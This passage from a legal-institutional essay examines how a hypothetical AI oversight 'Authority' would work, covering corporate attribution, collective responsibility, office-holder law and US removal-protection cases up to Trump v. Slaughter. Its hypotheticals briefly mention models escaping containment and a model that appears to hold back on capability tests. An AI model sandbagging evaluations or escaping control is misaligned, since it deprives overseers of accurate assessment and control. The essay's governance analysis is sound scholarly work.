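Courts have to decide cases before philosophers resolve this, so they use rules of *attribution*, which determine when a person's act or knowledge counts as the body's. English judges long looked for a company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 case about a ship that ran aground because of poorly maintained engines. Lord Denning later compared the people in charge of a company to its brain and the ordinary staff to its hands. The retired judge Robert Walker (2015), in *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, explains that the phrase suited the 1915 case because the company only owned ships and one person ran the whole business. In most companies, no single person fits the description for every purpose.

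The leading case on the modern approach is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), decided by the Privy Council in London, which was then New Zealand's highest court of appeal. Two managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company, had improperly used funds under its management to help buy 49% of a listed New Zealand company for NZ$18.2 million. A New Zealand statute required anyone who knowingly held a substantial stake in such a company to give notice, and Meridian gave none. Its board and managing director hadn't known about the purchase, so Meridian argued that it hadn't known either.

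Meridian lost in the New Zealand courts and again before the Privy Council in London. The New Zealand Court of Appeal had reasoned that the senior of the two managers was Meridian's directing mind. The Privy Council thought this label was unnecessary. It said a court should look first at the company's own constitution and at company law, which might provide, for example, that a vote of the board is a decision of the company. The court should then apply the ordinary rules of agency, under which an employee can sign a contract for her employer. If these rules would defeat the purpose of a statute, the court has to work out whose knowledge should count under that statute. The New Zealand statute was meant to get large shareholdings disclosed quickly, so the Privy Council counted the knowledge of whoever had bought the shares with the company's authority. Otherwise a board could avoid the duty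 by taking no interest in what its managers were buying.

Lord Hoffmann, who wrote the Privy Council's judgment, added that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. On this view, saying that a company "cannot" do something means that the rules would not treat anyone's doing it as the company's act. This closely resembles Hart's approach. It also means that the person whose act or knowledge counts as the company's may be quite junior. Walker describes a 1993 case in which a supermarket sold an 18-rated video to a boy of 14. The company had a defence if it had no reason to think that he was under 18, and the court held that the till attendant's knowledge was what mattered.

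The approach makes outcomes harder to predict. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) reports that most judges have adopted it, but criticises it for giving them and the parties too little guidance, which may be one reason appeals on the subject keep coming. An Authority could soon face this problem. Suppose its charter requires it to vote within 14 days of learning that a dangerous model has reached the open internet. An inspector at the developer's site sees the evidence on 1 May but doesn't tell the members until 1 July. Under the directing-mind approach, the Authority learns of the escape in July. Under *Meridian*, a court would consider the purpose of the deadline and would probably decide that the Authority knew in May.

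The case would be harder if the inspector had seen the evidence without understanding it, as OpenAI's engineers did in 2026, because she would have no knowledge to attribute to the Authority. The drafters could avoid the argument by starting the 14-day period when the raw data reach any of the Authority's staff, although the members might then have to vote before anyone had worked out what the data meant.

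Attribution also has limits when an insider betrays the body. In *Jetivia v Bilta* (2015), the UK Supreme Court refused to let directors who had used their company for fraud defeat its claim against them by arguing that their guilty knowledge was the company's too. Similarly, if a rival developer bribed the chair to push for a halt and the Authority sued the chair to recover its losses, the chair probably couldn't argue that the Authority had known about the bribe. The developer whose run was halted might still be able to treat the chair's conduct as the Authority's, so the same act can count as the body's in one claim and not in another. Attributing an act to the body also doesn't by itself remove the personal liability of the official who did it, though separate rules determine how far officials have to pay for mistakes made in their official role.

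### Rule by nobody

The main objection to an impersonal body is that responsibility disappears inside it. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". If tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, she argued, then this is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one left to ask. A developer might have this experience with the Authority. The chair says that the members voted for the halt, the members say that they relied on the inspectors' tests, the inspectors say that they followed the testing manual, and the author of the manual left two years ago. (Alexander Hamilton used a similar point in 1788 to argue for a single president.)

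So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it, even with all the facts. This is usually called the problem of many hands, after the political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. Thompson rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known or prevented. He also rejects blaming everyone equally, because that treats the official who objected like the one who pushed the decision through. He asks instead what each official contributed, and whether that official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

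He also gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. This matters for a voting body, where a member should answer for the decision she voted for, whether or not her vote tipped the balance. If all four office-holders vote for a halt that turns out to be a mistake, each can truthfully say that the order would have gone out without her vote. If that excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be at fault for a unanimous decision.

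Sometimes the individuals in an organisation bear too little blame between them for the harm it causes. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the captain assumed that someone had closed them, and managers ashore had turned down requests for a warning light on the bridge. An official inquiry blamed sloppiness at every level of the company. But the prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because the law then required proof that someone senior enough to count as its directing mind was personally guilty. Pettit has used the case to argue that the law should hold groups responsible as well as individuals. In 2007 Parliament passed an act under which a jury can convict an organisation of manslaughter for gross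 failures in the way its senior managers run it, without finding any one of them guilty.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to prevent such gaps by assigning responsibility in advance. They say that any organisation claiming control over a frontier system should be able to provide the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tested the stop, the organisation need only admit it. Before anyone acts on a decision, they want a written record of who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. The record should also name anyone who overrode a warning. The objectors' names would stay confidential, so that a junior engineer could object without risking her career.

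These demands are sensible, though there is little evidence that they would work. Rosenbacke and colleagues support them with a list of fifty older devices, from football referees to the cord any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line, but they say the list illustrates a principle and doesn't show that the devices would work for AI. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

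Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on an individual owner, which rules out a committee and so seems to count against the Authority, but they are not wholly consistent. Elsewhere they ask which "named person or body" owned a decision. They also propose an independent body, with five to seven publicly named members, to judge whether laboratories had properly answered questions about who holds control. It could not halt anything, but it would have to publish its reasons, and they want every judgement to carry a name. They seem to object mainly to groups whose decisions can't be traced to anyone.

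### Signing for the Authority

An advocate of the Authority can therefore accept most of what they ask for. The power can belong to the body while identifiable people sign for each use of it, give their reasons, and face consequences if they have acted badly. One of the fifty devices on the list, from Sweden's 1809 constitution, is a good model. The king held the power, but his decisions were void unless a minister also signed them, and the minister answered for them.

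The Authority's charter could make a halt order void unless the chair signs it and attaches a record of how each member voted on each ground, each member's reasons, and the strongest objection raised before the vote. In the case of A, B and C, the public would learn that A and B had found the model dangerous, that A and C had found the safeguards inadequate, and that only A had thought a halt justified. Another member would have to sign that record, since the chair did not take part in the case. Each year the Authority could report that it had, say, reviewed thirty runs, heard objections in nine of them, changed its mind in four and halted one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would look first at the four, because a count of halts alone might reflect either vigilance or poor supervision earlier. Once a year the Authority could also halt a small run that a developer had set aside for this test, while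 outsiders checked whether the computers stopped.

If the chair may refuse to sign an order she disagrees with, she has a veto, and the power to halt depends on one person again. If she must sign whatever the members vote for, her signature shows only that they followed the procedure. The second arrangement is better for the Authority, but it doesn't give Rosenbacke and colleagues everything they want. The chair answers for the procedure, A answers for both findings, and B and C answer for one finding each, so only A can fairly be asked to defend the halt as a whole.

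Rosenbacke and colleagues, in their sketch of a future rulebook, suggest a different division of labour in which a single supervisor could impose a short emergency stop and only the independent body could extend it. This makes clear who is responsible for the first decision and reserves the longer one for a group. It would also be faster than calling a meeting. An advocate who is strict about premise 1 will dislike it, since one person's will would be enough for a few days. That may be acceptable if the stop really does expire after, say, 72 hours, because a mistaken three-day delay to a training run does much less damage than an escape that nobody had the authority to interrupt.

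Signatures and reasons provide only what Rosenbacke and colleagues call answerability, the duty to explain oneself. They reserve "accountability" for cases in which the explanation can have consequences, such as a correction, a change in procedure or a penalty. They want reviewers to judge how people made a decision rather than how it turned out, and they give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. The Authority's members would face a similar temptation. A mistaken halt costs a developer $50 million, and the developer will complain loudly. A mistaken decision to let a run continue usually has no visible victim, because most badly contained models will not cause a disaster. Members who fear punishment may therefore come to err on the side of letting runs continue.

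Inaction is the hardest case for the advocate's reply, since there may be no order to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They recommend recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act. The Authority could do this by voting on every run above a certain size, so that members also had to give their names and reasons for letting one continue. But an inspector's decision that an odd result is not worth reporting would never reach the members, and recording every such decision would make the important ones hard to find.

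The reply also does not settle what to do when the failure is mostly the organisation's, as it was on the ferry. Fining the Authority would take money from the taxpayers it is supposed to protect. Thompson suggested in later work that inquiries should spend less effort on blame for past failures and more on redesigning organisations so that particular officials are responsible for preventing the next one. That would help a future Authority but do little for the people harmed by the first failure.

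Someone also has to impose the penalties. In the body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, members serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members can remove one of them. This keeps the laboratories from dismissing a member who criticises them. But the rule works poorly when the whole group has made the mistake, because the people who would have to punish each member voted the same way. An outsider, such as a minister, a legislature or a court, could hold the power of removal instead. The outsider could dismiss all four members for ignoring an obvious danger, but might also threaten to dismiss them for halting a training run at a company the outsider favours.

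## Separating an office from its holder, and limiting both

A halt order belongs to the Authority, so it stays in force even if a minister dismisses all four office-holders. Lawyers took several centuries to develop this separation between an office and its holder, and they worked out much of it by thinking about abbots, parsons and kings.

### How the office came apart from the person

In the twelfth century Pope Alexander III appointed an English abbot to judge a dispute, and the abbot died before finishing. Alexander ruled that the next abbot could carry on, because the letter of appointment had given the abbot's title and not his name. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz's *The King's Two Bodies* (1957) follows this reasoning from the Church to the English crown. The book's best-known example is a lease of Duchy of Lancaster land that Edward VI, who became king at nine, granted while still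 a minor. An ordinary landowner could have escaped such a lease by pleading his age. Judges under Elizabeth I held that a king could not, because he had both a natural body, which could be young, ill or foolish, and a "body politic", which was never under age and never died.

Once an office is distinct from its holder, others can invoke the office against him. Parliament used the doctrine this way in 1642, when it raised an army in the name of the King to fight Charles I.

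In two articles of 1900 and 1901, Maitland attacked English lawyers' version of this idea, the *corporation sole*. This is an office that the law treats as a legal person with only one member at a time. Bishops and parish parsons are the old examples. When a parson died, nobody owned the church's land until a new one took office, and lawyers could say only that the ownership was "in abeyance". A town or a college has no such gap, because the surviving members carry on. Maitland thought it even less sensible to describe the Crown as a corporation sole. For centuries a monarch's death had dissolved Parliament and removed many officials from their posts. Parliament had to fix these problems one at a time, and was still doing so in 1901, the year Queen Victoria died. He preferred to see the Crown as a corporation made up of the whole community, with the king at its head.

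The German sociologist Max Weber described another side of the separation in *Economy and Society* (1922). A modern official does not own her post. She receives a salary, keeps the office's money and files apart from her own, and cannot sell the job or leave it to her children. By contrast, a French judge before the Revolution could buy his seat and bequeath it, and British army officers bought their commissions until 1871. The Authority's members would have no right to sell the test results they handle, which is important because a rival developer might pay millions for them.

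Ownership did make judges more independent, though, because the king could not easily dismiss a judge who owned his seat. Montesquieu, who inherited a judgeship in Bordeaux and later sold it, defended the sale of offices in monarchies. A salaried official depends on whoever can stop her salary. Fixed terms and protection from removal are meant to give her similar security without making the office her property.

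### From Commissioner to Commission

The United Kingdom has just replaced the Information Commissioner, a corporation sole, with a board. The Commissioner enforced data protection and freedom of information law, and could fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. These powers belonged to the office. In 2026, the Cabinet Office went to a tribunal over whether it had to disclose if Boris Johnson had taken legal advice on the Covid lockdown. Its opponent was "the Information Commissioner", not John Edwards, who held the post.

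The monarch appointed the Commissioner for a single term of up to seven years. Only the monarch could remove him, at the request of both Houses of Parliament, and a minister first had to report that the Commissioner had committed serious misconduct or could no longer do the job. This protected him strongly from removal, but it left everything resting on one person. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Data Watchdog Gets a Makeover to Match Growing Demands* (2026) quotes the regulator's chief executive, Paul Arnold, calling that arrangement "almost preposterous" for an organisation of its size. He admitted that a single Commissioner could move quickly, but said that a new one brought a new vision every five years and regulated businesses had to adjust.

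The separation of office and holder was tested when Edwards himself stepped back on 26 February 2026 while an outside investigator looked into his behaviour at work. In June, after the investigator had found a case to answer, the Commissioner's staff, collectively known as the ICO (2026), announced that he was "unable to act". The statute then allowed Arnold, a deputy commissioner, to take over even the responsibilities that a Commissioner could not delegate. For more than three months before the announcement, Edwards had kept all the powers of the office while taking little part in its work. He announced his resignation on 19 June. *Initially maybe*, a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, points out that a Commissioner cannot simply resign and has to ask the King to relieve him.

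By then Parliament had already passed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which established the Information Commission as a body corporate, meaning a legal person distinct from its members, and transferred the Commissioner's functions to it. References to the Commissioner in older laws now generally mean the Commission. The act also lets a minister transfer property, staff contracts, debts and unfinished lawsuits to the Commission, so a company disputing a fine cannot escape it just because the Commissioner's office no longer exists.

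These steps took more than a year. Edwards became the Commission's first chair on 20 August 2025, according to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026). For ten months he was therefore both the entire old regulator and the head of the new one, which had no functions yet. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement* had forecast the handover for early 2026, but it took place on 30 September. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* records that the Commission then had seven non-executive members, an interim chief executive and no chair. The ICO reported that one of the board's first decisions was to make Maggie Carver deputy chair so that she could act as chair. She was still doing so on 26 November, when the ICO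 (2026) announced an independent review of its culture, accountability and governance, due in the first quarter of 2027.

The handover passed the regulator's powers, unchanged, from a single Commissioner to members who are collectively responsible for decisions. This is a larger change than the new powers in the 2025 act, which Parliament could have given to a single Commissioner. Mondaq's *What The ICO’s Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026) describes one of these, the power to make witnesses attend interviews. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, lets the members set their own quorum and voting rules so long as they publish them. They could therefore change the voting rule just before a close decision.

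Appointment and dismissal also changed. The chair keeps much the same protection as the Commissioner had. The Secretary of State appoints the other non-executive members after consulting the chair, and can dismiss them by written notice for causes such as serious misconduct or unfitness. A minister used to need both Houses to remove the regulator's one leader, but can now remove most of the non-executive members without asking Parliament, although he must state a cause and a court could examine it. In the Lords, according to Parallel Parliament, the government defended the new model as clearer and as commonplace among British regulators. Both points are fair, but the board has made the regulator less dependent on one person's conduct and, at least on paper, more exposed to a minister. An advocate of the Authority should want the chair's protection for all four office-holders.

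### Four bad days at the Authority

Suppose the Authority has halted a training run, the developer is losing $50 million, and a problem arises with the Authority's chair. English and American law differ in detail, but both would probably treat the situation as follows.

| What happens | Does the order stand? | Who is liable? | Who may sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair dies | Yes | The Authority | The developer, against the Authority |
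| Her appointment proves invalid | Usually, unless the developer objected in time | The Authority, and the chair if she knew | The developer, against the Authority |
| She took a bribe | Until a court sets it aside | The chair and the briber, perhaps the Authority | The developer against any of them, and the Authority against the chair |
| She orders something the charter forbids | No, though the developer may need a court to say so | The chair or the Authority, subject to immunities | The developer, usually to stop the order |

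**If the chair dies**, the three remaining members can enforce the order or lift it, and any lawsuit against the Authority continues. If the developer has sued the chair by her title in an American federal court, her successor automatically replaces her as the defendant under the rules of procedure. Her estate pays only for wrongs that were personally hers. But if the charter makes a halt void without the chair's signature, the Authority could be unable to issue a new one until someone appoints a replacement. The drafters should name a deputy in advance, as Parliament did for the Information Commissioner.

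**Her appointment proves invalid.** Suppose the charter requires the minister to consult the legislature before appointing a chair, but the minister forgot, and a developer's lawyer notices two years later, after nine halt orders. The *de facto officer doctrine* makes a person's acts binding despite a defect in their appointment, if they held the office openly and the public reasonably took them for its lawful holder. Without this doctrine, a clerical error could undo years of decisions on which other people had relied. Legislatures often write a similar rule into a charter. *Validity of things done*, a Scottish provision, protects a commission's acts despite a vacancy, a defective appointment or a member's later disqualification. OVIC's *Section 6T*, guidance from the Australian state of Victoria, cautions that such a clause cures only the defect in the appointment, and an act may still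 be invalid for another reason.

The doctrine also has limits. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard had objected in good time that two of the judges hearing his appeal held their posts unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court gave him a new hearing before properly appointed judges, since few people would raise such an objection if success brought them nothing. In 2003, the English Court of Appeal held that the doctrine does not help someone who knows she has no right to the post. A developer who challenges the chair's appointment at the first opportunity might therefore win a fresh vote, while one who waits two years probably would not. The charter could reduce the damage by providing that an order stands if it would have passed without the doubtful vote. For example, a halt that passed three to one with the chair in the majority would stand, because it would still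 have passed two to one.

If a rival developer pays the chair $1 million to vote for the halt, the corruption makes the order unlawful, but the inspectors will go on enforcing it until a judge intervenes. The English judge Lord Radcliffe said in 1956 that even an order made in bad faith "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead".

The order may be set aside even though three honest votes for it remain. In December 1998 the House of Lords set aside its own three-to-two ruling on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, because Lord Hoffmann, one of the five judges, had not disclosed his connection with Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Nobody accused Hoffmann, who also wrote the *Meridian* judgment, of corruption. In 2016 the US Supreme Court likewise held that a serious risk of bias in one judge invalidates a court's decision even if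 his vote made no difference, since he may have swayed the others. But if the model is dangerous, setting aside the order would release it because of something its developer's rival did. The charter should therefore let the three honest members vote again the same day without the chair.

The chair cannot keep the money. In the 1980s Warwick Reid, a Hong Kong prosecutor, took bribes and put some of the money into houses in New Zealand. The Privy Council held in 1993 that the Crown could claim the houses, including any rise in their value. Under English law the developer can also sue the chair for *misfeasance in public office*, the deliberate abuse of a public power by someone who knows that it will probably cause harm. The developer may be able to make the Authority pay as well, but misfeasance is hard to prove.

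**The chair orders something the charter forbids.** The chair is angry at a chief executive who insulted her, and signs an order on her own to delete a model's weights. The charter allows only halts, and only after a vote, so her order is *ultra vires* (beyond the powers the charter grants) and has no legal force. But a developer who ignores it risks penalties that may be ruinous if a judge disagrees. Its lawyers would rather ask a court to block the order first. In the United States, they may be unable to do this in federal court if the Authority belongs to a state, because the Constitution generally protects states from being sued there without their consent.

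*Ex parte Young* (1908) provides the usual way around this. In 1907 Minnesota cut the rates that railways could charge, with penalties so severe that no railway dared break the law to test it. Some shareholders sued in federal court, which ordered the state's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce the new rates. He tried to enforce them the next day, and the court held him in contempt. Young argued that a lawsuit against him was really a lawsuit against Minnesota. The Supreme Court replied that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law is "stripped of his official or representative character", so the order restrained Young as a private wrongdoer, not the state.

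This reasoning is strange because the constitutional right in question protected the railway only against the state. The Court had to treat Young's conduct as Minnesota's to find a violation, and as his own to allow a suit against him. Justice Harlan, the one dissenter, thought the majority was pretending. The pretence has lasted because courts need some way to stop officials from breaking the Constitution, but it mainly lets them issue orders about future conduct. The developer could use *Ex parte Young* to save its weights, but not to recover $50 million from the state's treasury. If it sued the chair for damages, it would run into the immunities that protect officials personally. If the chair had broken only a state charter, and no federal law, the developer would generally have to go to a state court.

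English judges also gave the victim somebody to name in court, but they held the office responsible, whereas the American court had treated the officer as no longer acting in his office. In 1991 the Home Office sent a teacher back to Zaire and then defied a judge's order to return him to Britain. The House of Lords held in *M v Home Office* (1993) that a court could find a minister in contempt, but it made the finding against the office of Home Secretary and not against Kenneth Baker, who held it at the time.

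### What a charter can rule out

The ultra vires doctrine limits a body only as tightly as its charter is worded. In 1875 the House of Lords held that a company formed to make railway carriages had no power to finance a railway in Belgium, even if every shareholder approved. Later statutes released ordinary companies from most of this rule, but it still binds public bodies, and a similar rule confines international organisations to their purposes. In 1991 the Lords ruled that a London council, Hammersmith and Fulham, had no power to speculate on interest rates, which made its contracts with the banks void. A court could enforce the limits in the Authority's charter in the same way, because the charter lists two grounds for a halt. If the charter instead let the Authority "protect the public from AI", a judge would struggle to find any order that exceeded its powers.

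A stated purpose also limits orders that meet the charter's literal terms. English courts have held since the 1960s that a minister must use a discretionary power to serve the purposes for which Parliament granted it. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous and badly contained models, and the members halt only one developer's model, to please an investor in the other developer. The order is unlawful even though both grounds for a halt are met.

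The charter can also divide the work of making rules, investigating and judging. A member who wrote the test for dangerous capabilities, ordered the inspection and ruled on the findings would be unlikely to conclude that the test was bad. The US Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to combine investigation and judgement in 1975, so American drafters cannot rely on the Constitution to separate them. Four people are too few to form three independent groups, so the legislature could define the dangerous capabilities, a director of inspections could run the investigations, and the members could only decide cases. The members would then know less about the model than the inspectors do. This weakens the advocate's claim that a standing body is better informed than a court, though the body would still have far more relevant expertise on its staff than a court does.

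The charter should require the Authority to give reasons for its decisions, because English law does not impose that duty on every public body. Reasons make *judicial review* effective. In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. In 1984 the English judge Lord Diplock grouped the grounds for review into illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety. American courts also require an agency to defend its order with the reasons it gave at the time. That rule could cause trouble for the Authority in the case of A, B and C, where premise-based voting produces a halt that only A thought justified. The charter should state that the majority's findings on the two grounds for the halt are the Authority's reasons. Otherwise the developer's lawyers will quote B and C in court to argue that the halt was unjustified.

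Judicial review also makes an agency's action easier to challenge than its inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the US Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. A developer could thus challenge a halt, while someone who feared the model's escape might have no way to challenge a decision to let the run continue. The members already have reason to fear a halted developer more than a worried public, and the prospect of litigation would give them another. One remedy would be to let a named outsider, such as a public advocate, demand a recorded vote and ask a court to enforce the demand.

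Time limits are simpler to apply than most of these rules. A single fixed term, like the old Commissioner's, spares an office-holder from having to please the person who could reappoint her. An expiry date on an order forces the body to justify it again. Under British law, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. Congress sometimes puts an expiry date on an institution's powers too. In 2015 it let the Export-Import Bank's authority to make new loans lapse for five months, during which the bank still existed and managed its old loans. The Authority's orders should expire, but its power to make them should not. If that power lapsed every five years, the developers could end it by delaying a vote instead of having to persuade the legislature to abolish it.

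### Who may change the charter

The Information Commissioner had a fixed term, protection from removal and a salary that only the House of Commons could set. The 2025 act ended these protections by stating that "The office of Information Commissioner is abolished." Parliament could do this because the protections it had created bound only the government.

*Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules are. Parliament tried something similar in 2011, when it passed an act that generally required the votes of two-thirds of the Commons for an early election. In 2019 Boris Johnson sought an early election three times and fell short of two-thirds each time. Parliament then set an election for December by passing a new act, which needed only a simple majority. The 2011 act had therefore made an early election harder only for a government that did not try to change the law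 or lacked the votes to do so.

A written constitution can make it harder for a hostile majority to remove the Authority's powers. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But those who hold the power to amend could still remove the Authority's powers if enough of them agreed.

The drafters might try to close the gap by adding clauses. Suppose clause 20 of the charter provides that only a two-thirds majority may change the other clauses. A bare majority could then repeal clause 20 and change the rest afterwards. A clause 21 protecting clause 20 would itself need protection, and so on. It would be neater for clause 20 to cover itself. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, argued in 1969 that a rule cannot coherently govern its own replacement, because the new rule contradicts the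 one that is supposed to make it valid. That seems too strict. A chess club whose rules require a two-thirds vote can use one to adopt a three-quarters rule without confusing anyone. A more serious problem is that a self-protecting clause works only if judges and officials treat it as binding, and no clause can make them do that. Hart thought every legal system ultimately depends on such a practice among its officials.

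The regress therefore ends with the people who can amend the charter, and the drafters can choose who they are. If changes need the consent of the Authority's own members, the legislature cannot weaken or repair the charter on its own, and four people control the terms of their own power. (A company that puts control of its board in a trust moves the same problem to whoever can amend the trust.) If a simple majority of the legislature is enough, a developer with good lobbyists has a chance to weaken the charter every year. A reasonable compromise is to require the consent of two bodies chosen by different people, such as both houses of a legislature in two successive sessions. This would also delay good amendments, which is a real drawback when the technology changes every few months. The drafters could therefore entrench the Authority's independence and the grounds for a halt, and leave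 the technical definitions to ordinary legislation, though much would then depend on which definitions count as technical.

### Who interprets the rules

The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 promised "a government of laws and not of men". Read literally, this would be a better version of premise 1, because nobody's will would count at all. The English bishop Benjamin Hoadly had already given the standard reply in 1717, when he said in a sermon before George I that anyone with absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver, whoever first wrote them.

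The Authority's charter requires a finding of "inadequate safeguards". Suppose a developer's seal has stopped all but two of 10,000 escape attempts, and an engineer noticed both within an hour. Someone must decide whether that is adequate, because the charter does not settle it. The legislature could leave less to decide by requiring software that cuts the power whenever a model breaks into more than 60% of a set of test networks. But someone would still have to choose the 60%, build the test networks, keep them up to date, and decide what to do about a model that scored 55% and seemed to be holding back. The software would move much of the judgement from four named members to engineers unknown to the public. It would also have to work correctly on systems that did not exist when they wrote it.

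Rules can still constrain someone whose rulings are final. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a game whose scorer makes final rulings. The scorer's calls count even when they are wrong, but he is still trying to apply the scoring rule, and the players can see his mistakes. If he awarded points as he pleased, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Most cases are also easier than the 10,000 escape attempts. If a model can barely write a working program, a member who found that it can break into a well-defended network would be lying, and any engineer who saw the test results would know it.

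Rules therefore limit their interpreters when other people can compare a ruling with the text and do something about a bad one. That is enough for premise 3 in the case of a single member, because the other members, a court and the legislature can all check her. The premise is less secure if all four members agree on a bad reading, and it fails if whoever controls them also controls the judges. Giving a different institution the last word changes who interprets the rules, but someone still has to interpret them. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which moved that work from officials to judges.

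A legislature can try to stop courts from questioning an official body's decisions. In 1950 Parliament did this for a commission that distributed compensation for British property lost abroad. A mining company, Anisminic, had lost property in Egypt during the Suez crisis, and the commission rejected its claim. In 1969 the House of Lords held that the commission had misread its own rules, so its decision did not legally count as a decision and the ban did not apply. By interpreting the ban this way, the judges remained the final interpreters of the commission's powers, a role Parliament had tried to give the commission itself.

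## Whether US law allows an independent federal AI commission

Premise 4 of the advocate's argument was that constitutions permit a body like the Authority. The US Constitution probably lets Congress create a federal commission with the power to halt training runs. But since June 2026, Congress has almost certainly been unable to stop a president from dismissing the members of such a commission.

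The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws (Article I), the president the power to carry them out (Article II) and the courts the power to decide cases (Article III). The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so Congress creates departments and commissions to help. Article II's Appointments Clause governs how their officers are appointed. The president nominates senior officers and the Senate approves them. For "inferior" officers, who work under a more senior one, Congress may leave the choice to the president alone, a court or the head of a department. The Authority's members and chair would have nobody above them except the president, so the president would nominate all four.

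The Constitution's only provision for removing officers is impeachment, in which the House of Representatives accuses an officer of serious wrongdoing and the Senate can remove him. Congress has often given office-holders *removal protection*, a rule that allows their dismissal only for stated causes. Politicians and judges have argued since 1789 about whether Congress may do this.

### Three earlier cases

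President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Myers sued for his pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held the statute invalid. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president has to carry out the laws through other people and must be able to remove those for whom he can no longer be responsible.

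Nine years later the Court seemed to change direction. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for back pay and won. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not use the president's power. Congress later created many more commissions with protected members.

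In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection for an agency's single director but left *Humphrey's Executor* in place for commissions with several members. Three justices, including Chief Justice Roberts, suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. For the next six years, someone drafting a charter for the Authority could reasonably have thought that four office-holders were enough to make removal protection constitutional.

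### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same commission and statute. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

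Roberts's argument for the majority begins with Alexander Hamilton. In Federalist 70, an essay defending the draft Constitution, Hamilton wrote that a group in charge of the government "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because its members blame one another and the public cannot tell who deserves punishment. The framers knew this arrangement well from the states, where most governors could act only with a council's consent, and they chose a single president instead. In Federalist 72, Hamilton called the people who run the departments the president's "assistants or deputies". Roberts infers that if these deputies could use the president's power against his wishes, the country would have several executives and voters could not hold the president responsible for the deputies' actions. He concludes that the president must be able to dismiss them at will. Roberts adds that the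 first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first departments and treated dismissal as a power the president already had.

This argument applies to the FTC only if its members use the president's power. The Supreme Court found that they do when they make binding rules, investigate companies and order them to comply on pain of penalties, and bring lawsuits for the United States. Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the observation that a body with no executive power at all may fall outside the rule.

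Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution's silence on dismissal leaves the matter to Congress and the president, who together have created commissions with protection from dismissal for well over a century. She read the debate of 1789 as settling only that a president may dismiss officers when Congress has made no other rule. Roberts replied that if dismissal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons.

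The historical evidence is less clear than Roberts's reply suggests. Hamilton wrote in Federalist 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" an officer. Roberts notes that scholars still debate whether "displace" meant "remove" or "replace", and he prefers to rely on the logic of the essays as a whole. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves considerable room for Sotomayor's view that nobody had settled the question.

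Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress gave the commissions broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them, but now the president controls them all. Gorsuch wrote that a company the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by one agency, but not a series of actions by several. Congress would also struggle to take the powers back. It granted them by simple majorities, but a president can veto their repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants judges to limit the powers, for example by demanding clear permission from Congress before an agency claims an extraordinary power.

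### The Authority after Slaughter

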